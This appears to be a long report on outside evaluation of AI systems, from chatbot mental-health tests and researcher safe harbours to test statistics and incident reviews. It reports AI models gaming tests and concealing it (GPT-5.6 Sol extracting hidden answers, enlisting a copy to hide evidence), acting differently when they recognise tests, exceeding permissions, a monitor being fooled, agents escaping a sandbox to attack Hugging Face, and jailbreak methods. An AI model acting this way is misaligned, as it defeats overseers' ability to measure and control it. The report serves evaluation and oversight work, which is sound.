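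CCDH had tested ChatGPT alone in 2025. Its researchers rated more than half of 1,200 replies as potentially harmful, according to The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*. ChatGPT often gave a warning and then detailed advice on drugs, extreme diets or self-harm. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how the chatbot recognises and responds to sensitive situations. The testers could easily pose as a child because new users only had to enter a date of birth, which ChatGPT did not verify, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

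Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, and a Stanford laboratory spent four months testing chatbots by posing as teenagers with mental health problems, as Klein (2025) reports in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*. They sent thousands of messages to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots missed what Common Sense Media (2025) calls "breadcrumbs", signs of a crisis that a teenager reveals one at a time. The chatbots did much worse in longer conversations, according to Harrison Dupré in *Fundamentally Unsafe*, so a test that used only single messages would have made them look safer than they were.

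A product can even become unavailable before a test ends. In a later review of five mental health apps, Common Sense Media (2026) reports that Earkick, which had more than 250,000 users, disappeared from Apple's App Store during testing.

### Transluce's simulated users in crisis

*Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026) describes a much larger test, although three companies helped with it. Transluce wrote 157 personas of people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and a computer program played them in more than 50,000 conversations averaging about 20 messages each. The test covered 77 model versions that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges looked for 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

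Newer models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide directly. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining problems often began with a practical task, such as helping to write a story about suicide or a farewell letter, even though earlier messages suggested that the user was in danger. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) adds that models increasingly combine good and bad behaviour in one reply, for example by suggesting that the user seek support and then writing the letter anyway. A judge that only checked for a helpline number would miss the bad behaviour in such replies.

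Many of the personas were deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages don't show how often the models fail real users. They are more useful for comparing models, since each model can be tested with the same simulated people. The automated judges are a weaker part of the method, especially for stories and role play, where clinicians have less evidence about what harms people. Half of the 14 behaviours were of this exploratory kind. Transluce checked its judges against human labels and published the transcripts, so other researchers can dispute individual verdicts.

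The companies' help improved the test. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real conversations and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the personas more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also gave it special access to compare their apps with the API. Apart from banners with sources of help, the models were generally no safer in the apps than through the API. This finding is useful to other testers, who mostly use the API because it is easier to automate. But Transluce couldn't make the comparison for GPT-4o and other older models, which were no longer in the apps.

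Transluce published a template of its agreements with the three companies, though Anthropic's employees supplied about a third of Transluce's income in 2025. None of the companies disputed the findings in their replies to Axios. OpenAI said the report showed "encouraging progress", Google said Gemini "continues to improve", and Anthropic welcomed the report as a guide to where its safeguards work and where they could be better.

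### Conversations that users donate

A persona behaves as its author imagines a person in trouble would, but real people may behave differently. The researcher Moore had tested chatbots with invented messages. In one, someone who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, and GPT-4o expressed sympathy and then listed some. According to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, Moore then decided that simulations weren't enough and turned to real chat records. These can show how an ordinary conversation drifts towards delusion, and whether the person or the chatbot leads it there.

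The AI Observatory collects such material on a larger scale. It combines seven sets of conversations with models such as Claude and Gemini, all shared with the users' consent, Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anka Reuel, one of its leaders, points out that no independent source can confirm what AI companies publish about the use of their products. Donated conversations provide only a partial check, because donors may differ from other users and can leave out whatever embarrasses them.

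A company has far more complete records, but it decides who may study them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside researchers asked questions about Claude's use and received only combined results, not raw conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, material that might help people misuse Claude, and accuracy. Anthropic says in its terms for the pilot that researchers were free to publish findings "inconvenient" for the company. The accuracy review is the most likely to cause disputes, because companies and their critics often disagree about what is accurate.

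### Terms of service, account bans and the law

Testing whether a chatbot will help plan an attack requires asking it to, which usage policies generally forbid. OpenAI's terms of use also forbid customers to extract replies automatically or bypass safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. The film artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had shown that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from famous films. Midjourney banned Southen's account and later a replacement account.

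A ban can also end the researcher's other projects that use the same product. Longpre and colleagues say some researchers therefore choose less sensitive subjects, or share their findings only with friends. This evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

Prosecution is less likely. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and for years it was unclear whether this included breaking a website's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to open fake profiles on job websites to look for discrimination, and a federal court held that breaking the terms would not be a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told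 prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but this policy may not cover tests for other problems, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to a teenager. A company can also still sue for breach of contract.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates a separate problem by forbidding people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and one already covers security research. Supporters of AI research asked for another to cover the study of bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models.

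In October 2024, the Copyright Office advised against exempting this research from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption. The next set of exemptions is due in 2027. The Office accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles came mostly from account bans and terms of service, which an exemption wouldn't change. If the Office is right, researchers need promises from the companies, or a law that limits what companies can put in their terms.

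### The safe harbour proposal and its critics

Longpre and colleagues had asked companies for two such promises in March 2024. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people for good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws, and under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for it. To decide who qualifies, a company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or give reasons for each suspension and hear appeals. The proposal did not rely on the companies' own access programmes because researchers believed these favoured people who knew someone at the company.

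In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Adoption is voluntary, so a researcher still has to check each company's terms before starting.

Critics worry that a safe harbour would also protect bad actors, since someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. This risk seems small for the legal promise, which would protect only people who follow published rules. Criminals who use anonymous accounts already have little fear of being sued for breaking the terms of service.

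The technical promise is riskier, because suspending an account is one way for a company to stop misuse while it is happening. If a model gives someone working instructions for growing a dangerous virus, the company can't take them back when it later discovers that the person lied. For subjects like this, it makes sense to vet researchers beforehand. But most of the audits described above don't carry this risk. A journalist who asks about an earthquake, or a researcher who poses as an unhappy teenager, learns nothing that could hurt anyone else. Companies could protect this work with much lighter checks.

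### Reporting flaws and earning bounties

Software companies have long asked outsiders to report security flaws, and many pay a reward, called a bug bounty. AI companies have copied the procedure, which usually works like this:

1. The tester records the exact messages and replies, the date, the product and its settings, and repeats the attempt to see how often it works.
2. The tester checks which flaws the company's policy covers and what kinds of testing it allows.
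3. The tester sends a private report that explains who could be harmed and how.
4. The company tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is, and decides whether to fix it and pay.
5. The tester publishes after the repair or after an agreed time, which in software security is often 90 days.

In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT could leak its training data. When they told it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually printed passages it had memorised, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published at the end of November.

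This procedure depends on one company being able to fix the flaw, but models from different companies often fail in the same way. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd characters that made openly available models answer forbidden requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. A tester who finds such a flaw has to report it to each company separately, under different rules, and may not know which companies are affected. In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed a central body that would pass one report to every affected developer, as coordination centres already do for ordinary software.

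Confidentiality terms can prevent testers from warning other developers about a flaw their systems may share. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get past its biological safeguards on all ten of its test questions. It admitted only vetted participants, who had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the replies and their findings. Secrecy is reasonable because a working prompt is dangerous, but a participant who suspected that the same prompt would work on Gemini couldn't warn Google without OpenAI's permission. An exception for private reports to other affected developers would allow such warnings without making the prompt public.

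Companies also choose which flaws they will pay for. OpenAI's public bounty for safety flaws, opened in March 2026, covers attacks that hijack an AI agent through text it reads but excludes ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Bounties suit flaws that someone can demonstrate and a company can repair, but not a chatbot's frequent small errors. The journalists in the EBU study could have submitted about 1,200 faulty answers separately, but the important finding was how common such answers were.

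## When a test result says something about the deployed system

Journalists in the EBU study found a significant problem in 45% of the chatbot news answers they graded. The rate may differ in real use, where other people ask other questions and the products have changed since the study. Even an evaluator with far more access than the journalists would have to justify generalizing from the test to real use.

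Suppose a developer's model gets 90% of the questions in a medical exam right. A hospital builds a chatbot on this model and tells patients that it is right nine times out of ten. The hospital could be wrong for several reasons:

- Exam questions contain the facts a doctor needs, but patients often leave out the symptom that matters. The exam tests medical knowledge, and the hospital's claim is about advice.
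- The developer let the model reason for several minutes about each question, while the hospital chose a faster setting to save money.
- The hospital added instructions to keep replies short, so patients use a different system from the one that took the exam.
- In June, the developer replaces the model with a newer one that nobody has tested.
- The model recognises the exam and takes more care over it than over a patient's rambling message.

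The exam result doesn't establish that the chatbot is right nine times out of ten. It may still be, since the newer model could be better than the old one.

### What the score measures

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In its example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that alone doesn't show expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. The guide draws on *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), whose idea of validity comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. A test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another, so nobody can certify a benchmark as valid in general.

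A test can also contain the right tasks but measure the wrong property of the system. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to an American guide on testing, argues that most benchmarks measure accuracy and neglect reliability. Suppose two AI agents each complete 90 of 100 tasks on average. One always fails the same ten, while the other has a 90% chance of success at every task on every attempt. If the test is run five times, the first agent will complete 90 tasks in all five runs, but the second will complete only about 59 in all five, because 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the ten tasks it fails, but can't do the same for the second, which could fail at any task.

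An accuracy score also counts a badly formatted report and a deleted database as one failure each. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and checked the full records of what the agents did. On a simulated customer service desk, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the final scores didn't reveal. The researchers used few benchmarks and call these findings preliminary. Still, a shop that wants an agent to issue refunds would learn more from knowing about these wrong charges and refunds than from the average score.

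### Elicitation and the version in use

Elicitation means getting a model to show the full extent of an ability. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, a low score caused by confusing instructions or repeated refusals proves very little. But a hospital that wants to know how its chatbot normally performs needs to test it with the settings patients will get, because the best score an expert could get from the model would mislead the hospital.

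The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most detailed official advice on this in *Best Practice*, which government institutes from nine countries and the EU completed in July 2026. *Best Practice* warns against tuning a test on the questions that produce the final score. For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whichever prompt the evaluator uses. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result can expect a score of about 59%, and the extra nine points are luck. The document therefore suggests using a few questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for one final measurement.

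Evaluators also have to choose whether to test with safeguards such as filters on or off. A test with them off measures the model's ability, while a test with them on measures what a customer could get out of it. If a report doesn't specify the setting, its results don't support a conclusion about either.

The same model can perform differently depending on who runs it. Companies that host a model may limit how much text it can take in, or store its weights with less precision to save money. Faults in the hosting software can also affect performance. The guidance advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate any large difference. This catches a broken copy of the model, but not a change the operator makes after the test, such as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

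### What 3,000 clean trials can rule out

Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 conversations at random from real use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.1%.

With any higher rate, more than 95% of such samples would have contained at least one failure. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. For a chatbot that has ten million conversations a day, the results are as follows:

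| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true number of failures could be zero, but 3,000 trials without a failure can't rule out 10,000 a day. That many failures would be an excellent result for spelling mistakes but a terrible one for encouragement of suicide, and few outside evaluators could afford the three million trials in the last row.

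The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If an automated grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 a day. Independence between trials matters even more. An evaluator who sends 100 prompts 30 times each has 3,000 replies, but if the prompt determines whether the system fails, the replies amount to only 100 independent trials. The bound is then about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

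Trials that don't represent real use can make a system look better or worse than it is. Suppose a system handles 10 million conversations a day, 1% of them very long, and the test includes only short ones. The system could fail in all 100,000 long conversations each day without affecting the result. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 30 long ones. If the system failed in none of those, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in long conversations would still be 9.5%.

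An evaluator who worries about long conversations could test 1,500 long and 1,500 short ones. Suppose 150 of the long ones fail and none of the short ones do. The raw failure rate is 5%, but the evaluator has to weight each group by its share of real use:

0.99 × 0% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.1%.

Transluce's figures for simulated users in crisis would need the same weighting. The evaluator would have to know how common each kind of conversation is, and usually only the operator has that information. Before a release, even the operator can only guess at it from its earlier products.

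### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the API and failed to get a stable measurement, despite having unusually good access. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide for outside assessors on setting up its coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check. METR detected more cheating by this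 model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

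None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that steals the answer might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting the theft as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success measures skill at beating the test. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. More runs might have narrowed the intervals but wouldn't have settled which treatment to use.

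METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The conclusion may well be correct, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own figures and little on METR's test.

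METR was also somewhat reassured because OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents of cheating and concealment by the model. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. This is a weaker inference, because clumsy misbehaviour is the easiest kind to catch. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. In some of the incidents, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

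OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

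### How often models recognise tests

GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned a lot about the test environment. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it in several ways that are easy to confuse.

One way to find out whether models can recognize a test is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Scores were measured in AUROC, the measure used earlier for lie detectors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat that company's older ones. In a similar 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, the best of nine models scored 0.83. The two benchmarks used different transcripts, so the difference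 between 0.83 and 0.89 isn't a reliable measure of progress.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, so researchers also count how often models mention it themselves. When the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) checked whether Claude models would sabotage safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). In 2025, Anthropic had reported that such remarks by Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training, so the rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen within months from near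 zero to almost American levels.

A model may recognize a test without saying so, so Anthropic also examines activations. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an automated judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the choices changed. From the 43% alone, readers can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse in real use.

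Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but models may still recognize them from the tasks. UK AISI studied how the coding tool Claude Code sends its requests and built a close imitation. It then ran the imitation on tasks taken from its own staff's use of the tool. When the models compared these sessions with real ones, most did worse than chance at telling them apart, and the best was right only 62% of the time. But the models could still pick out the sabotage tests because the tasks were suspicious, such as a request for help making an AI model less inclined to protect itself, which an ordinary programmer rarely makes.

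### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this conflicts. Apollo and OpenAI found that removing thoughts about testing from o3's reasoning nearly doubled its covert actions. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most small effects on several open models' answers.

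In November 2026, peralice tried a simple version of the experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line at the start of the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the results as very tentative and chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, so other wordings may have less effect.

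*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what the test was for. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use.

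Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference to their results. Telling them the true purpose of the evaluation substantially improved their results, and giving them a false purpose made the results substantially worse. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line mentioned both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. If so, evaluators should try to find out what a model thinks the test is for, as well as whether it knows it is being tested.

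An auditor's identity can also affect the result. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models answered apparent employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models' reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer did.

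Evaluators can't correct a score for a model's awareness of being tested when they know neither the size nor the direction of the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Declining was probably more useful to readers than giving a favourable verdict with a caveat.

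### The comparison with Volkswagen

Official car emissions tests had a similar problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

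Outsiders found the discrepancy in 2013, when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had researchers at West Virginia University measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The two Volkswagens among them emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the American limit. The researchers hadn't set out to expose fraud, and their measurements couldn't show why the emissions were so high. American regulators followed up and threatened to withhold approval for Volkswagen's new models, and the company admitted to the software in September 2015.

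Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that treated tests differently, but a language model can learn to do this without anyone intending it, so its developer may be as surprised as the auditor. Investigators could find the instructions in the car's software once they knew to look, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. On the other hand, cars that recognised the test always looked cleaner in the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's models looked worse in their tests.

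Examining what a model does in real use is the closest equivalent to a road measurement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. A car produces exhaust on every drive, so a few trips are enough to measure it. But a model may get a good opportunity to sabotage research only once in a million sessions, and an auditor who waited for one would find the fault only after it had caused damage. Records of real use are therefore better for finding common faults, but auditors still need artificial tests to find rare and dangerous ones.

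### What standards require

AEF-1 deals mainly with the evaluator's independence and access, while other documents cover the measurement itself. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of its guide AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as voluntary advice in three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft covers statistical uncertainty and recommends that evaluators qualify their claims. It also suggests publishing transcripts, though only as an "emerging" practice. The Princeton researchers want it to add repeated runs, reworded instructions, and reports of the worst outcomes as well as the average.

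The international guidance builds on the NIST draft and is aimed at outside evaluators. It asks them to:

1. write down the purpose of the evaluation and define what it measures before running it;
2. explain why the chosen benchmark measures that;
3. check automated graders against human judgements;
4. record the model version, the host, the settings and whether safeguards were on;
5. keep full logs and read some of them, looking for cheating and misunderstandings;
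6. report uncertainty, and any remarks by the model about being tested.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows the value of reading logs. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores would have counted the model's cheating as success and reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours.

The guidance concentrates on automated tests of what models can do. It excludes red teaming, expert assessments, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much AI helps people do something. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, and doesn't explain how to build a new test or how to interpret results. So it can help an evaluator produce a trustworthy score, but is much less help in deciding whether that score supports a claim about real use.

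Some of these gaps may close soon. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will turn to agents next, and its Singaporean member has written about testing whole systems instead of models alone. In August, NIST (2026) published a draft framework for assessing AI systems and their effects in real use. In November, NIST invited comments until 22 February on a draft about how to measure the help people get from AI (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

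Reporting formats have the more modest aim of letting readers judge how good a test was. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a template for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. It covers what threat a test represents, how the evaluator elicited the model's abilities, how people performed on the same tasks, and how the results affected decisions. The same year, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards, which describe the circumstances of an audit, including who did it, what access they had, what they left out and who reviewed the work. Readers need both formats. For METR's evaluation, an audit card would disclose OpenAI's right of approval, and a STREAM-style report would show how METR had counted the cheating.

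### Access, evidence and early standards

In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR had the raw reasoning and a special version of the model, but no test that could reliably measure the model's ability. The title of the Brookings article on embedded evaluators, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, fits this case. Chiodo made a related point about documents, telling Krywko that giving an auditor a million of them has "exactly the same effect" as giving none, because the auditor can't get anything done. He wants auditors to talk to staff, who can explain which documents matter.

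This doesn't justify refusing access. Without the reasoning and logs, METR might have missed how much the model cheated and published a more confident, less accurate figure. But access only lets an evaluator gather evidence. An outsider who uses a public account to show that a chatbot misstates a shop's refund policy has better evidence for that narrow claim than METR had for its time-horizon estimate.

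Krywko reports that there is not yet a common standard for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. A standard would help, but adopting one now could make weak methods permanent. Automated benchmarks are cheap and easy to compare, so a regulator might require them first. The international guidance warns that automation favours whatever a machine can easily score. If a company must pass a particular test to sell its product, it also has a strong reason to tune the product to that test. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that this is already happening, because the same competitive pressures shape both the models and the measurements.

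The Volkswagen case supports this worry. The official test was precise, repeatable and the same for every manufacturer, which made it easy for software to recognise. The EU later kept a laboratory test but added measurements on real roads, where traffic and weather vary. A standard for AI could similarly require evaluators to disclose their methods, keep some questions secret and compare test results with real use, but let them replace a benchmark that stops working. This would make audits harder to compare, but a fixed benchmark doesn't allow a meaningful comparison either once models have learned to recognise it.

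## Outside reviews of incidents and company risk claims

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its public release, to learn what the model could do. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An audit of OpenAI's products would not have covered that model.

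### Why reviewers look at whole companies

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Model 2, which the company used only internally. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that anyone who tracks only product launches will miss the day most employees get a new model, though those employees may already be using it to build the next one.

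The danger also depends on how the model is deployed. An agent that can change a company's code without review is more dangerous than the same agent when a person checks each change. Anthropic therefore makes three claims in its report: that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Testing a model's abilities mainly helps to check the first claim. To check the claim about safeguards, a reviewer needs to know what the company's monitors have caught and missed.

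In November 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would assess each company "as an entity" at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time. It later called this much more promising for judging the risk of misalignment than the usual assessment of a single model at its public release. A regular schedule also lets reviewers avoid the rush before a launch. But a review of a whole company depends more on the company's terms, because only the company can provide its internal models, monitoring records and staff, while anyone can test a public chatbot.

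### Four companies with the right to leave silently

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first such exercise, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May.

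The report examines whether agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the problem as a detective might:

- **Means.** Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as the results were cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents did something egregious to gain lasting power.
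- **Opportunity.** In a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started, a METR researcher worked inside the company and played the part of a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

The last result is less serious than it sounds, because the researcher could plan in private notes, while a model has to do its difficult planning in its chain of thought. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that would survive a determined effort by the company to shut it down. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

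This joint report did not need the companies' approval, an improvement on earlier agreements. But each company could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

Each company could also leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR doesn't report that any company left, but readers might never find out if one had. Silent departures could distort the results of a larger exercise. If ten companies joined, four had serious problems and three of those four left, readers would see serious problems at one company in seven (14%) instead of four in ten (40%). The distortion was probably small here, since four of the largest American developers stayed.

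METR made other concessions to keep good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learned that the quality of monitoring varied, but not which company's monitoring was worst.

### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI itself asked for an outside review of the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR sent two people, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to join them. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

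1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The agreement excluded other questions from METR's proposal, such as whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and repairs. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why the company had failed to stop them.

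OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both facts, which OpenAI had disclosed at a security conference, were outside the investigation's scope.

#### Six days on site

The investigators first had two days at OpenAI and about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and interviews with nine researchers. The extra visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly.

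The investigators couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from running tests such as giving the model a solvable task to see whether it still misbehaved.

The investigators also had far too much to read. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, so it was helping to investigate an incident in which it had been involved.

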